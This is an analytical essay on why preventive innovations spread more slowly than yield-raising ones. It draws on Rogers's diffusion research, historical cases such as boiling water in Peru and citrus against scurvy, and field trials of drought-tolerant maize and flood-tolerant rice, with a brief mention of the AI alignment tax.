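# Why preventive innovations spread more slowly than performance-improving ones

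## What diffusion research says about preventive innovations

A preventive innovation is a new practice or device, such as a vaccine, insurance policy or contraceptive, that someone adopts now to lower the chance of an unwanted later event. A performance-improving innovation soon gives its adopter visibly more of something wanted, such as a bigger harvest from better seed. Researchers who study how new ideas spread have argued since at least the early 1980s that preventive innovations spread more slowly. Their usual explanation is that the adopter gives something up now for a benefit that comes late, may never come, and is hard to see if it does.

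The argument began in research on farming and public health and has more recently been applied to artificial intelligence. An alignment method is a technique for making an AI model behave as its users and its developer (the company that trains and releases it) intend. Using one may require the developer to spend money or time, or to give up some of the model's capability. This sacrifice is called the alignment tax, or safety tax. Some alignment methods are meant to prevent rare catastrophes, so companies might put them off for the same reasons that householders put off buying insurance.

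### How an ordinary innovation spreads

Most of the theory goes back to Everett Rogers, an American communication scholar who interviewed Iowa farmers about weed spray for a doctoral thesis in the 1950s and later wrote the field's standard textbook. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003) defines diffusion as the process by which the members of a social system communicate an innovation to one another through certain channels over time. An innovation only has to seem new to the adopter, the person or organization that decides whether to take it up.

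The share of a population that has adopted an innovation usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. A few people adopt in the early years. Adoption speeds up at around 10 to 20 percent, because by then enough adopters are talking to neighbors and colleagues who have not yet decided. It slows again when few people remain to convince. The rate of adoption is how fast the share rises, so a steeper curve means the innovation is spreading faster.

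The classic case is hybrid seed corn, which the rural sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross studied in two Iowa communities, publishing their results in 1943. All but two of their 259 farmers adopted the seed between 1928 and 1941. Only 10 percent had adopted it by 1933, but 40 percent had by 1936. Farmers typically first heard of the seed from a salesman, but most often named neighbors as the people who persuaded them. They all began by planting it on part of their land, usually about an acre, and the average farmer waited another three or four years before planting all his corn acreage with hybrids.

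Hybrid corn was profitable, and anyone could see its results in the field, yet the average farmer took about nine years to adopt it after first hearing of it. A preventive innovation that takes a decade to catch on is therefore not obviously slow, unless another innovation offered to the same people spread faster.

Rogers explains differences in speed mainly by five attributes, all of them as adopters perceive them and not as an engineer would measure them:

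- Relative advantage is how much better the innovation seems than what it replaces, whether in money, convenience, prestige or satisfaction.
- Compatibility is how well it fits the adopter's values, past experience and needs.
- Complexity is how hard it seems to understand and use. This is the only one of the five that slows adoption as it rises.
- Trialability is how far an adopter can experiment with it on a small scale.
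- Observability is how easily other people can see its results.

Hybrid corn did well on most of these, though scholars have disagreed about which of them mattered. Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, the third edition of the same textbook, writes that the economist Zvi Griliches explained about 30 percent of the variation in the seed's rate of adoption by its profitability, and expected sociological variables to cancel out in the long run. Rogers called it ridiculous to treat economic factors as the sole predictors, and agreed with later work that credited both profitability and observability. This disagreement matters for prevention because, if profitability alone determined adoption, an insurance policy and a bag of seed with the same expected return would spread at the same speed.

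### What makes an innovation preventive

Most later writers use the definition in the 1983 edition, where Rogers describes a preventive innovation as a new idea that someone adopts to avoid "the possible occurrence of some unwanted event in the future." Because the event might not have happened anyway, the reward is uncertain and the motive to adopt is weak. His examples include seat belts, inoculations, soil conservation and earthquake preparations. In a 1987 chapter, *The diffusion of innovations perspective*, he contrasted preventive innovations with the many that immediately give people more of something they want, and added low-salt diets and burglar alarms to his examples. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, a short paper for people who work on addiction, Rogers (2002) emphasized that the adopter acts at one time to avoid a condition at another, and that delayed rewards are part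 of why diffusion is slow. Other fields have also adopted the term. In *Diffusion of Innovations and HIV/AIDS*, Bertrand (2004) applied it to measures that stop HIV transmission.

Many products prevent something and also do something else, so *Exploring the Preventive Quality of Innovations in Adoption and Adoption Intention* (Kuperstein Blasco, 2023), a Finnish doctoral dissertation, refers to a "preventive quality" that an innovation can have alongside others. Preventing a harm also differs from removing one that has already arrived. Iowa farmers took an average of 2.1 years to decide on the weed spray that Rogers asked about, compared with nine years for hybrid corn. If people cared less about avoiding losses than about making gains, farmers should have taken longer to decide on the spray, which averts a loss, than on the corn seed, which produces a gain. But a farmer can see the weeds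 before spraying and see them die afterwards. The slow spread of preventive innovations probably has more to do with the harm being out of sight than with the fact that it is a harm.

Preventive innovations tend to score predictably badly on some of the five attributes. Rogers counts the immediacy of a reward as part of relative advantage, so a benefit that is years away makes the whole innovation look worse. Trialability is also a problem, because a household can try out the device but not the benefit. After a month with a burglar alarm, the owner knows how annoying it is but not whether it prevents burglaries. Kuperstein Blasco lists some apparent exceptions, such as a 30-day free trial of antivirus software, or solar panels that supply only part of a home's electricity. Both let the buyer test cost and convenience, but not whether the product stops cyberattacks or limits climate change.

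The benefit of a preventive innovation can be hard to observe even when the innovation works perfectly. Suppose a harm strikes one in a hundred unprotected households each year, independently of the others, and a new device prevents it completely. A family that watches twenty unprotected neighboring households for five years will see the harm once on average, but the chance that it never sees the harm is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. More than a third of such families would therefore have no evidence from their own street that the device works, whereas the corn farmer could see the benefit on one acre in one summer.

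Seeing a device is different from seeing its benefit. Rogers reports that solar water heaters in California came in clusters, three or four to a block, while many other blocks had none. People could see the panels and ask the owner about them. This kind of observability can help a preventive innovation spread widely even if nobody sees the event it prevents, provided the owner has something good to report in the meantime.

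The other two attributes depend more on the case, and the problems they cause are not unique to prevention. Rogers thought soil conservation spread very slowly among American farmers because it seemed to conflict with the high value they placed on production. Some preventive measures also rely on a chain of cause and effect that adopters cannot check, as with germs in drinking water.

### Four obstacles that usually travel together

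Rogers tends to describe the trouble with prevention as one thing. It is at least four, and they call for different remedies.

One explanation for the slow spread of preventive innovations is that their rewards are delayed. Soil that a farmer keeps on the field this year will feed crops for a long time, so the benefit is fairly certain but comes late. If delay is the obstacle, bringing some of the reward forward should speed adoption, and how common the harm is should matter little.

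Uncertainty about whether a benefit will come is a separate obstacle from delay. Insurance can pay out the month after someone buys it, but in most years it pays nothing because nothing has happened. If uncertainty is the obstacle, adoption should rise with how likely people think the harm is, and innovations that prevent common harms should spread with little difficulty.

The benefit of a preventive innovation is also hard to see. An inoculated child who stays healthy looks the same as an uninoculated child who stays healthy, so adopters may not know they have benefited. An informative event, in which protected and unprotected people visibly fare differently, could help. For example, a drought lets farmers compare drought-tolerant seed with ordinary seed. More exposure to the harm should then speed adoption, but only after the harm has struck where people can see it.

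The remaining obstacle is that the benefit may go to someone other than the adopter. Rogers's definition leaves this out because he assumes that people adopt to protect themselves, which is often not true of organizations. A factory owner who fits a guard to a paper-cutting machine pays for it, but the guard protects the workers. Better evidence that the guard works may have little effect, because the owner may already believe it does. A law, a lawsuit or a subsidy should have more effect because it changes the owner's costs.

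Real innovations face a mix of these obstacles, and some performance-improving ones face them too. An orchard takes years to bear fruit, for example, and a new crop may fail. The two examples that Rogers made famous show how hard it can be to tell which obstacle was large enough to matter in a particular case.

### Boiling water in Los Molinas

The textbook opens with a failed campaign in Los Molinas, a village of 200 families on the coast of Peru. The village had three sources of water, and all of them showed contamination whenever anyone tested them. A health worker named Nelida spent two years trying to persuade housewives to boil their families' drinking water. She visited every home several times, and 21 families between 15 and 25 times each. A doctor gave public talks in support. By the end, 11 families had started boiling their water.

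Rogers, drawing on a 1955 account by Edward Wellin, reports the eleven families as about 5 percent of the village. They were also just over half of the 21 families Nelida concentrated on, so persistent personal attention worked fairly often. But it took an impractical amount of work, something like thirty to fifty visits for each family that changed its habits. The campaign failed more because the practice did not then spread from those families to their neighbors than because Nelida could not persuade people.

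Part of the story fits the theory of preventive innovations well. One housewife who refused, Rogers's "Mrs. C," asked how germs too small to see or feel could hurt a grown person, and thought that poverty and hunger were enough to worry about. Her doubt about germs is almost exactly the theory's point that the benefits of prevention can't be observed. But uncertainty about whether people would fall ill can hardly have been the obstacle, since waterborne disease was common in the area and patients cured at a clinic often soon came back with the same infection.

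Rogers himself instead blames incompatibility with local beliefs. Villagers classified foods, drinks and medicines as "hot" or "cold", largely regardless of temperature, and believed that only sick people should drink boiled water. Children learned early to dislike its taste. Mrs. A, who did boil her water, had a sinus infection and thought of herself as ill, so boiling was consistent with the custom. Mrs. B came from a family of migrants from the Andes, feared lowland diseases, and had no standing in the village to lose. Other women would not have copied either of them, and Nelida had passed over the women they would have copied. Poorer women, who had the least free time, saw Nelida as a snooper who had come to inspect their kitchens.

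Any of these would also have slowed the spread of an innovation with an immediate reward. A new cooking pot that only sick people were supposed to use would not have sold either. To isolate the effect of prevention, a researcher would need to know how the same women responded when the same visitor promoted something with a quick benefit during the same two years, but the case has no such comparison.

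### Lemon juice in the British navy

On long voyages, scurvy killed more sailors than battle and accidents. Vasco da Gama lost 100 of his crew of 160 to it after sailing in 1497. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster took four ships toward India and gave the men on one of them three teaspoons of lemon juice a day. They stayed healthy. On the other three ships, 110 of 278 men had died of scurvy by the halfway point, and Lancaster had to transfer sailors from the healthy ship to crew the others.

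The next experiment in Rogers's account came in 1747, when the naval physician James Lind gave scurvy patients on HMS *Salisbury* oranges and lemons or one of five other supplements, among them vinegar, cider and sea water. The patients given citrus recovered within days and helped to nurse the rest. The navy adopted citrus in 1795, 194 years after Lancaster's voyage, and the Board of Trade did the same for merchant ships 70 years later, in 1865. Rogers points out that the navy readily accepted new ships and guns in the meantime.

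The comparison of citrus with ships and guns is weak evidence for the theory. It has the contrast the theory needs, between a preventive and a performance-improving innovation offered to the same adopter, but the remark about ships and guns is a single sentence, with no dates or rates of adoption to compare with those for citrus. A gun is also an odd example of an immediate reward, since it too has no value until there is an enemy to fight. It does have trialability, because an officer can fire it before any battle and see how far the shot goes.

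Citrus should also have spread quickly, according to the theory. Scurvy was a likely danger within a single voyage. A captain could test the juice on one ship, as Lancaster did, and the result was easy to see. Of the four obstacles, the best fit is that the Admiralty made the decision while the sailors got most of the benefit, but the Admiralty also had reason to care because it kept losing trained crews.

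Rogers offers other explanations for the delay, and none of them depends on prevention. Other remedies had supporters, Captain Cook's reports from the Pacific did not support citrus, and Lind was not prominent in naval medicine. The details of the case suggest two more reasons. The *Salisbury* ran out of fruit after six days, which suggests that keeping a fleet supplied was difficult. Also, nobody could explain why citrus worked, because chemists did not isolate vitamin C until the twentieth century. An official choosing among lemons, vinegar and cider had only a couple of small trials to go on and no theory to help him judge which results to trust. Lancaster's trial had only one treated ship, and Lind's tested a cure for men who were already ill, so it did not directly show that citrus would keep healthy men well. The delay was terrible, but Rogers uses the story to show that good ideas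 do not spread on their own, and it is better evidence for that than for the claim that preventive ideas spread more slowly.

### How much evidence there is

Diffusion research includes thousands of studies, but few directly test whether preventive innovations spread more slowly than others. Rogers and his colleagues counted 6,811 general findings in the 1,084 empirical publications available in 1968, and 58 percent of these findings dealt with why some people adopt earlier than others. Rogers complained that researchers had put little effort into studying the differences between innovations, and in the early 1980s he thought the proportions had barely changed. When he introduces the claim that preventive innovations spread slowly, he supports it with a list of examples.

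Studies that compared innovations only partly support the usual explanation for why preventive innovations spread slowly. Frederick Fliegel and Joseph Kivlin asked 229 Pennsylvania dairy farmers to rate 33 innovations on 15 attributes. The innovations that farmers saw as most rewarding and least risky spread fastest, as expected if delayed and uncertain benefits slow adoption. Trialability and observability mattered less, which fits poorly with an explanation that relies heavily on both. However, these were commercial farmers buying equipment and methods mostly intended to make money, so the finding may not apply to prevention.

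Such studies also share a weakness that Rogers admits. Researchers usually asked people to rate an innovation after it had spread, a practice he called "postdiction." Someone who has used an innovation for years will naturally say it had great advantages, so a high rating may be a result of adoption as much as a cause.

Slow cases of prevention come to mind because they are slow, which is another risk in arguing from examples. Rogers's own book includes cases that don't fit the pattern. American cities quickly adopted ordinances against smoking in public places, and some 2,400 had them by 2002, although the diseases that secondhand smoke causes are as delayed and uncertain as any. This may be because clean air in a restaurant is an immediate benefit. The Dvorak keyboard, which Rogers presents as far faster than the standard layout, prevents only some typing errors and sore wrists, yet very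 few people have adopted it since 1932. His figures for its superiority deserve some caution because his references include work by the inventor. But if he is right, an innovation with a large, immediate benefit can still fail, as this one did, because typists already know another layout. His list of innovations that take decades to reach full use includes the metric system as well as seat belts.

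How fast a preventive innovation spreads can depend as much on the setting as on the innovation. Rogers describes two South Korean villages that differed little in income or schooling, where the national family-planning program promoted contraception equally. In one village 57 percent of eligible couples had adopted it, compared with 26 percent in the other. He attributes the gap to what neighbors and village leaders thought of contraception.

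Kuperstein Blasco's surveys of Finnish households about solar panels are the most direct recent attempt to measure the effect of prevention itself. In one survey, with 365 responses, people said when they intended to buy a system. Four ordinary attributes of innovations predicted their answers, but none of the questions about prevention made a significant difference. A later survey, with 297 responses, covered a contract under which another company owns the panels and the household pays for the electricity. Here the panels' preventive quality, their contribution to limiting climate change, raised the intention to sign and was the strongest predictor in the statistical model, ahead of relative advantage.

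So people can find prevention attractive, which the theory of weak motives would not predict. The contract may have allowed other motives to show by removing the purchase price, which Kuperstein Blasco names as one of the largest barriers to buying panels. This is a guess, because the two surveys differed in their questions and methods as well as in the offer. Neither survey included a comparison product without the preventive quality. Solar panels are also an impure case of a preventive innovation, because they produce electricity and their climate benefit goes almost entirely to other people.

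The larger difficulty with asking about intentions is that a respondent who says yes to a climate-friendly contract gives up nothing and may enjoy giving that answer. According to Rogers, surveys in countries such as India and Pakistan found that 80 percent or more of parents of childbearing age knew about contraception and favored using it, but only 15 or 20 percent used it. Poor supply and fear of side effects probably account for some of that gap, so it does not measure only the weakness of preventive motives. Still, a survey of intentions could find strong enthusiasm for a preventive innovation that hardly anyone adopts.

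Kuperstein Blasco also studied actual decisions by organizations, interviewing 20 people about five Finnish school buildings. The interviews suggested that future benefits, such as less mold and healthier indoor air, did not deter municipalities from choosing wood. Officials used those benefits to argue for spending more. But because the municipalities in all five cases had preferred wood, the interviews cannot show how often the same arguments fail.

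### What might speed adoption up

If diffusion researchers have identified the obstacles correctly, several remedies follow, and Rogers discusses most of them in the 1983 edition. To close the gap between approving of an innovation and adopting it, he recommends a cue to action, an event that turns a favorable attitude into behavior. Many women, for example, adopted contraception after a pregnancy scare. A program can also create a cue, for instance by paying people when they adopt, which adds an immediate reward where there was only a distant one. But payment attracts different people, often the poorest, and those who adopted for the money have less reason to continue. This makes disadoption, or giving up an innovation after adopting it, a serious risk for anything that works only with continued use.

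In a field experiment in Iowa, a free trial of a new weed spray shortened the time farmers took to decide by about a year. People who cannot run a trial of their own may learn from someone else's, especially if the demonstrator is a person whom others already consult. Nelida lacked such a demonstrator in Los Molinas. It is less clear how much a demonstration helps when the harm is rare, because the demonstrator will usually have nothing to show. A product's name can also make a difference in such cases. The Indian government sold many more condoms after testing several words for them and choosing "Nirodh," from the Sanskrit for protection.

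Another approach is to take the decision away from the individual. Rogers finds that innovations generally spread fastest when a few people with authority decide for everyone, but he warns that the others may evade the decision in practice. Social pressure can have a similar effect without a formal order. At a meeting in one Korean village, an official lectured on intrauterine devices and asked for a show of hands. Eighteen women volunteered and went straight to a clinic. Rogers remarks that many cultures would find this abhorrent.

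Another approach is bundling a preventive feature with something the adopter already wants. Rogers drew the idea from agriculture, where advisers in India and elsewhere recommended improved seed, fertilizer and other chemicals as a package because farmers seemed to adopt the whole more readily than the parts. He noticed that some merchants also tied an unwanted product to a desirable one. Bundling appeals for preventive innovations because the buyer no longer has to be convinced that the harm is likely, or even think about it. But Rogers conceded that the package approach, though it seemed sensible, had little empirical support in diffusion research. A study of 107 Mississippi farmers found that most adopted either all or none of three linked corn-growing practices, while 8 percent chose combinations that did not work.

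## Insect-resistant cotton and drought-tolerant maize

Bt cotton and drought-tolerant maize show fairly clearly how much the rarity of a harm can slow the spread of a preventive innovation. Bt cotton carries genes from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, and makes its own insecticide against bollworms, the caterpillars that eat cotton bolls. Breeders developed drought-tolerant maize by selecting plants that still set grain when rain runs short in the middle of the season. Bollworms do damage in most seasons, while mid-season drought comes in only a few. Farmers pay for either seed at planting and collect any benefit at harvest a few months later, so a difference in how fast the two spread can't come from a longer wait for the benefit, or from one person paying while another benefits.

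Bt cotton is also technically preventive, because it only averts losses. But a farmer who loses part of the crop to caterpillars nearly every year will have trouble distinguishing it from seed that yields more.

### How fast Bt cotton spread

American farmers could first buy Bt cotton in 1996. Five years later they were planting it on about 37 percent of the country's cotton acres, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Use of insect-resistant cotton and corn seeds increased quickly*. The trade magazine *Agri Marketing* puts the share at 15 percent in 1997 and 92 percent by about 2020. Some poor farmers adopted it faster. In four villages in Warangal, a cotton district in southern India, farmers had not begun planting Bt seed in 2003, and nearly all were using it by 2007.

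In *Stochastic Benefit Streams, Learning, and Technology Diffusion*, the agricultural economists Lybbert and Bell (2010) called the speed of Bt cotton's spread among small farmers in India, China and South Africa unprecedented. In a later article for a general audience, Lybbert attributed this speed to benefits that are "almost impossible to miss." The gap between a Bt field and an ordinary one grows with the number of bollworms, so farmers learn the most about the benefits in the years with the worst infestations.

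Other researchers doubt that Indian farmers were learning from their fields. In Innovations Report's *Study explores the effect of genetically modified crops on developing countries*, the anthropologist Glenn Stone argues that farmers had stopped doing so and were relying purely on one another. He describes villages switching from one fashionable seed to the next in a market so chaotic that farmers often could not tell what they were planting. Firms renamed seeds that had fallen out of favor and sold them again, and one recent favorite was identical to four other seeds on sale. Glover, in *Is Bt Cotton a Pro-Poor Technology?*, adds that Bt cotton's performance varied a great deal and that its supporters reported it selectively.

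If Stone is right, the Indian boom is poor evidence that visible benefits speed adoption, because any seed can become fashionable. Price caps on cotton seed in some Indian states also helped Bt cotton spread. This objection applies less to the American figures, though they don't show why farmers switched either. Lybbert and Bell's argument therefore depends less on how fast Bt cotton spread than on what a farmer would have to do to judge drought tolerance.

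### Why drought tolerance is hard to judge

Maize is most vulnerable to drought around pollination, when dry weather can cause the male and female parts of the plant to mature at different times. Breeders looked for plants in which the two still mature together. The resulting seed protects against drought at this stage, but it does little or nothing if the rain fails just after planting or fails so badly that the whole crop dies.

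Bt cotton's advantage keeps growing as the pest gets worse, but Lybbert explains that the advantage of drought tolerance peaks at a certain severity of drought and fades quickly beyond it. This advantage also depends on the timing of the rain, the terrain and the soil, so two neighbors who plant the same seed in the same year may see different results. Small farmers usually have poor soil and no irrigation, and their yields vary for many other reasons, a variation Lybbert calls "background noise."

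Lybbert and Bell modeled how farmers learn about the two kinds of seed and predicted that drought-tolerant crops would spread four times more slowly than Bt crops. They also predicted that vulnerable farmers would take four times as long as less vulnerable ones to reach 90 percent adoption. Vulnerable farmers are the ones donors most want to help, but they suffer most in extreme droughts, when the seed is most likely to fail. Climate change could slow adoption further if it makes extreme droughts more common, and not just moderate ones.

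The yield advantage that farmers are supposed to notice was much smaller in their own fields than on research stations. On the stations, where breeders carefully timed when to withhold irrigation, the new maize yielded up to 137 percent more than comparable varieties. Boucher, Carter and colleagues (2021), in *Bundling Genetic and Financial Technologies for More Resilient and Productive Small-scale Agriculture*, cite an analysis of field trials by one of their co-authors, Laura Paul, in which drought-tolerant maize yielded about 15 percent more in a moderate mid-season drought and 7 percent more in normal rain. Even these gains came from trials in which most farmers were commercial growers using fertilizer at recommended rates.

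### How many droughts a farmer would need

Farmers have trouble seeing the benefit of drought-tolerant maize because droughts are rare and yields vary for many other reasons. Suppose a farmer plants drought-tolerant maize on one plot and ordinary maize on another. In a drought year, the tolerant plot yields 20 percent more on average. But each plot's yield also varies, with a standard deviation of 30 percent, because of weeds, pests, patches of bad soil and other factors unrelated to the seed.

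If those other influences are independent, the gap between the two plots has a standard deviation of about 42 percent (30 percent times the square root of 2), which is twice the size of the effect. If yields are also normally distributed, the tolerant plot would do worse than the ordinary one in just under a third of drought years.

Averaging over several droughts reduces the noise. After *n* comparisons the standard error of the average gap is 42 percent divided by the square root of *n*. A common rule of thumb for telling a real difference from luck is that it should be at least two standard errors from zero. Writing *d* for the advantage in a drought year and *s* for the variation in each plot, this requires

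*n* = 8*s*² / *d*²

With *s* at 0.30 and *d* at 0.20, *n* is 18. If drought comes one year in five, a farmer working alone would wait about 90 years for 18 drought years. Even then, the farmer would have only an even chance of seeing a gap of at least two standard errors, because 18 is the number at which the expected gap equals two standard errors.

The farmer also has to know to count only the drought years. If the seed makes no difference in normal years, a farmer who compares the plots every year is looking for an average advantage of only 4 percent and, by the same formula, would need 450 seasons to detect it.

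The number of seasons a farmer needs to confirm a benefit falls with the square of the benefit's size. If Bt cotton saved 60 percent of a normal harvest in a season of heavy bollworm attack, two such seasons would be enough. A 20 percent advantage would take a lone farmer 18 years to confirm, even if it appeared every year. Bt cotton may therefore be easier to learn about partly because its effect is large as well as frequent.

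Eighteen farmers who run the same comparison and share their results need only one drought, provided that the other chance events affecting their yields are independent from farm to farm. Pooling results averages out the noise but doesn't shorten the wait for a drought, because a drought tends to reach all the neighbors or none of them. With a drought one year in five, the average wait is five years, and there is about an 11 percent chance that none comes in ten.

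Pooling results over a wider area would also shorten the wait for a drought. If five regions each had a drought one year in five, independently of one another, at least one of them would have a drought in about two-thirds of years. A seed company or a farm advisory service can collect results on that scale, but a farmer would then have to trust results from strangers' fields with different soil.

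Farmers try new seed on a neighbor's word, as most of Ryan and Gross's corn farmers did, without waiting for two standard errors. The calculation is better read as a measure of how little they can learn from their own fields, and so of how easily a bad or merely uneventful season could change their minds.

### After a drought and after a quiet year

Boucher and colleagues spread their trial of drought-tolerant maize across parts of Mozambique and Tanzania that tended to dry out in different years, so that they would not have to wait years for a drought. The trial followed roughly 3,000 households from 2015 to 2018.

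The researchers grouped similar communities in threes. Farmers in one community could buy drought-tolerant seed, those in another could buy the same seed with insurance, and those in the third were offered neither. Households in the first two communities received a trial pack of one or two kilograms, and seed companies then sold the seed before each of the next two seasons. The insurance added about 20 percent to the seed's price and covered severe losses that the seed could not prevent. It paid out in replacement seed for the next planting, mainly when satellite estimates showed that yields in the area had fallen below about 65 percent of their average.

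Without protection, a mid-season drought cut yields by about 134 kilograms per hectare, or a quarter. Offering farmers in a community the tolerant seed raised yields in such a drought by 259 kilograms per hectare in the first season of sales and by 118 kilograms in the second. Only about half of the households offered the seed planted it, so the effect on those that did was presumably larger.

Boucher, Carter and colleagues later published the study in *The Economic Journal* as *Bundling Genetic and Financial Technologies for More Resilient and Productive Small-Scale Farmers* (2024). Their main conclusions held, but their loss estimates were lower. *Genetic and Financial Innovations Improve Resilience in Mozambique and Tanzania*, a UC Davis brief on the published version, puts the loss at nearly 15 percent after a mid-season drought and nearly 30 percent after a severe shock, compared with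 25 and 50 percent in the working paper. The brief also reports that the drought-tolerant seed almost completely offset the loss from mid-season drought.

There are two reasons for caution about the protection itself. Most of the farmers normally planted unimproved local seed, and the trial had no group that could buy improved seed without drought tolerance, so some of the benefit may have come from other qualities of the new varieties. The assignment was also less random than the researchers planned. In Tanzania, the treated communities had to be ones where an aid organization had already set up village seed dealers, and treated households had higher yields from the start. When the two districts responsible for this imbalance were dropped, the estimated protection in the first season fell to 80 kilograms, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

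Boucher and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of household would spend on seed and fertilizer, and how much land it would plant with maize, depending on whether its area had suffered a severe loss the season before. The spending figures are in dollars adjusted for purchasing power.

| Household | After no severe loss | After a severe loss |
|---|---|---|
| Offered neither seed nor insurance | $59 on 2.1 hectares | $4 on 1.5 hectares |
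| Offered insured drought-tolerant seed | $45 on 2.1 hectares | $133 on 3.0 hectares |

Unprotected households nearly stopped buying inputs after a disaster. Households with access to the insured seed spent more than twice as much after a disaster as unprotected households that had not suffered one. Access to the tolerant seed without insurance had a similar effect after a mid-season drought. The drought reduced spending by $34, while access to the seed raised it by about $95. The researchers attribute this to farmers seeing the protection work and then trusting it enough to risk more money on the crop.

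The result is less certain than the table suggests, because only 6 percent of the 902 households in the insured group, or about 54, had a severe loss in the first season of sales. Those households were probably clustered in a few places, since the insurers measured losses by zones of two or three villages. The result for mid-season drought is more reliable because about 370 households in the group that could buy only the seed had one.

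Farmers who had seen no shock moved the other way, cutting their spending by an estimated $11 if they were offered the seed alone and $29 if it came with insurance, though neither estimate differs significantly from zero. Households offered the insured seed had also expanded their maize land by about a third of a hectare in the first season, relative to the untreated group, but those with no severe loss had given up nearly all of that increase by the second. Across everyone offered the seed alone, including those who did see a drought, the share planting it fell from 54 to 50 percent, and in the insured group it fell from 48 to 42 percent. These are small declines, and the trial covers only one change of season, but they would soon matter if the same share quit every year.

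The contrast could reflect learning, or a drought may simply remind people that droughts happen. Boucher and colleagues tested the reminder explanation by checking whether shocks in the year of the trial packs had increased use of the seed and insurance in the next season. They found no sign of an increase and took this as evidence against the reminder explanation. The finding is also a little hard to reconcile with their own explanation, learning. More than three-quarters of treated households had a mid-season drought that year while growing a small patch of the new maize. If seeing the seed work persuades people, some of those households should have bought more.

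The average farmer uses about 25 kilograms of seed a year, so a trial pack was enough for only a small area. Many farmers in Mozambique lost everything that season, including whatever they had grown from the trial pack, and had little money left. So farmers can go through a drought without learning the seed's benefits if they planted too little of it or the drought was too severe.

Another possibility is that farmers invested more because the insurance paid out in seed at planting time, when they could plant it immediately and had less chance to use it for something else. This can't fully explain the increase, because farmers with only the tolerant seed got their benefit at harvest and also invested more afterwards.

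Boucher and colleagues note that farmers in a Chinese insurance program also pulled back after years without a payout. They contrast both cases with an experiment in Mozambique by Michael Carter, Rachid Laajaj and Dean Yang, in which a single subsidy for improved seed and fertilizer led to rapid, continued use that spread to others in the recipients' communities. This contrast is closer to the comparison needed to test the theory of preventive innovations, because improved seed and fertilizer raise yields in most years. But the Mozambique experiment involved different farmers, and its subsidy also makes the results hard to compare.

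### When the harm is too severe

Farmers also stop using seeds for reasons other than quiet years. *Technological Innovations, Downside Risk, and the Modernization of Agriculture* (Emerick, de Janvry and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of flood-tolerant rice in 128 villages in the Indian state of Odisha. The seed, Swarna-Sub1, is genetically almost identical to Swarna, a popular local variety, but can survive about two weeks under water. The trial is a cleaner test than the African one because the two varieties differ in little besides this protection.

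In June 2011 the researchers gave five farmers in each of 64 villages a five-kilogram bag of seed. That September a flood covered about 40 percent of the plots in the study. The next year there was almost no flooding, and 76 percent of the recipients planted the seed again. They had to save it from their own harvest because no shop sold it yet. The seed had also begun to spread from neighbor to neighbor. By then, 13 percent of the other study farmers in villages where the researchers had given seed away were growing it, compared with 3 percent in the remaining villages.

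Boucher and colleagues cite this trial as another case in which farmers who saw no flood stopped growing the flood-tolerant rice. Emerick and colleagues report instead that farmers most often stopped because flooding killed the crop in the first year, typically on low ground where water stood for longer than the plants could survive.

This is the fading benefit that Lybbert worried about. In a 2024 article for CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centers, Lybbert and Mina Karasalo stressed that drought-tolerant maize is not drought-proof. A farmer who first sees it tested in a drought beyond its limits will probably stop buying it. They expected farmers to adopt and abandon the maize erratically before settling on a long-run strategy. A severe drought can therefore mislead farmers about the maize's value, and more frequent disasters won't necessarily speed adoption.

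### Larger harvests in ordinary years

In the year without a flood, recipients in the Odisha trial also harvested about 283 kilograms more per hectare, or 10 percent. The new rice should have performed like the old that year, so the extra rice must have come from changes in how they farmed.

Recipients spent about 10 percent more on fertilizer, almost all of it on types that farmers apply early in the season, when a later flood could still wash the investment away. They were 36 percent more likely to take out a loan. More of them transplanted seedlings by hand, which takes more labor than scattering seed but yields more. Emerick and colleagues estimated that the extra costs used up only 37 percent of the extra revenue.

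They then compared this gain with the direct value of flood tolerance. A plot in the study had a 19 percent chance of flooding in a given year, and the seed could save at most about 2 tons per hectare in a flood, or no more than 380 kilograms a year on average. The 283 kilograms from changed behavior therefore made up at least 43 percent of the total gain.

A preventive innovation can become a performance-improving one once people trust it. But the bigger harvest does little to start adoption, because it comes only after the farmer has decided that the protection is real and bought extra fertilizer. In Odisha, the free seed and the first-year flood probably helped farmers reach that point. The information sheet that came with the seed had photographs of it outperforming ordinary rice after flooding, which may also have helped convince them.

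### Why American farmers did not need to wait

Drought-tolerant maize spread quickly in the United States. Companies began selling it in 2011, and McFadden, Smith and Wallander's *Climate, Drought Exposure, and Technology Adoption* reports that its share of maize acres rose from about 2 percent in 2012 to 22 percent in 2016. Its speed can be compared with that of other new traits, such as herbicide tolerance, which lets farmers spray weeds without killing the crop. The figures for herbicide-tolerant soybeans and cotton come from the USDA Economic Research Service's *Recent Trends in GE Adoption*, and those for the two older maize traits come from AgroPages, an agricultural news site.

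| Trait and crop | Share of US acres | Share four years later |
|---|---|---|
| Herbicide-tolerant soybeans | 17% (1997) | 68% (2001) |
| Herbicide-tolerant cotton | 10% (1997) | 56% (2001) |
| Bt cotton | 15% (1997) | 37% (2001) |
| Drought-tolerant corn | 2% (2012) | 22% (2016) |
| Bt corn | 1.4% (1996) | 19% (2000) |
| Herbicide-tolerant corn | 3% (1996) | 7% (2000) |

Drought-tolerant corn spread roughly as fast as Bt corn and much faster than herbicide-tolerant corn, although weeds come up every year where anyone can see them. These numbers don't show the fourfold gap that Lybbert and Bell predicted. Herbicide tolerance spread many times faster in soybeans than in corn, so differences between crops and their seed markets can easily outweigh the effect of how often a trait is useful. The comparison across decades also slightly favors drought tolerance, because genetically engineered seed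 was a novelty in 1996, while by 2012 nearly three-quarters of corn acres had some engineered trait.

McFadden and colleagues used a 2016 national survey of cornfields to examine whether farmers had adopted drought-tolerant maize because of a recent drought or because they farmed in a dry place. In their main analysis, neither the worst drought on a field in the previous five years nor the number of months of severe drought made a significant difference to adoption. But an increase in long-run drought risk roughly from moderate to severe, measured over a century, was associated with a 20-percentage-point rise in adoption.

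That last figure falls to about 11 points and is no longer statistically significant once the researchers allow for each area's average temperature and rainfall, although warmer places still adopted more. Since dry places also tend to be hot, it is hard to tell whether dryness or heat mattered. Seed companies had also concentrated their early marketing on the dry western Corn Belt, so some of the pattern may reflect that marketing.

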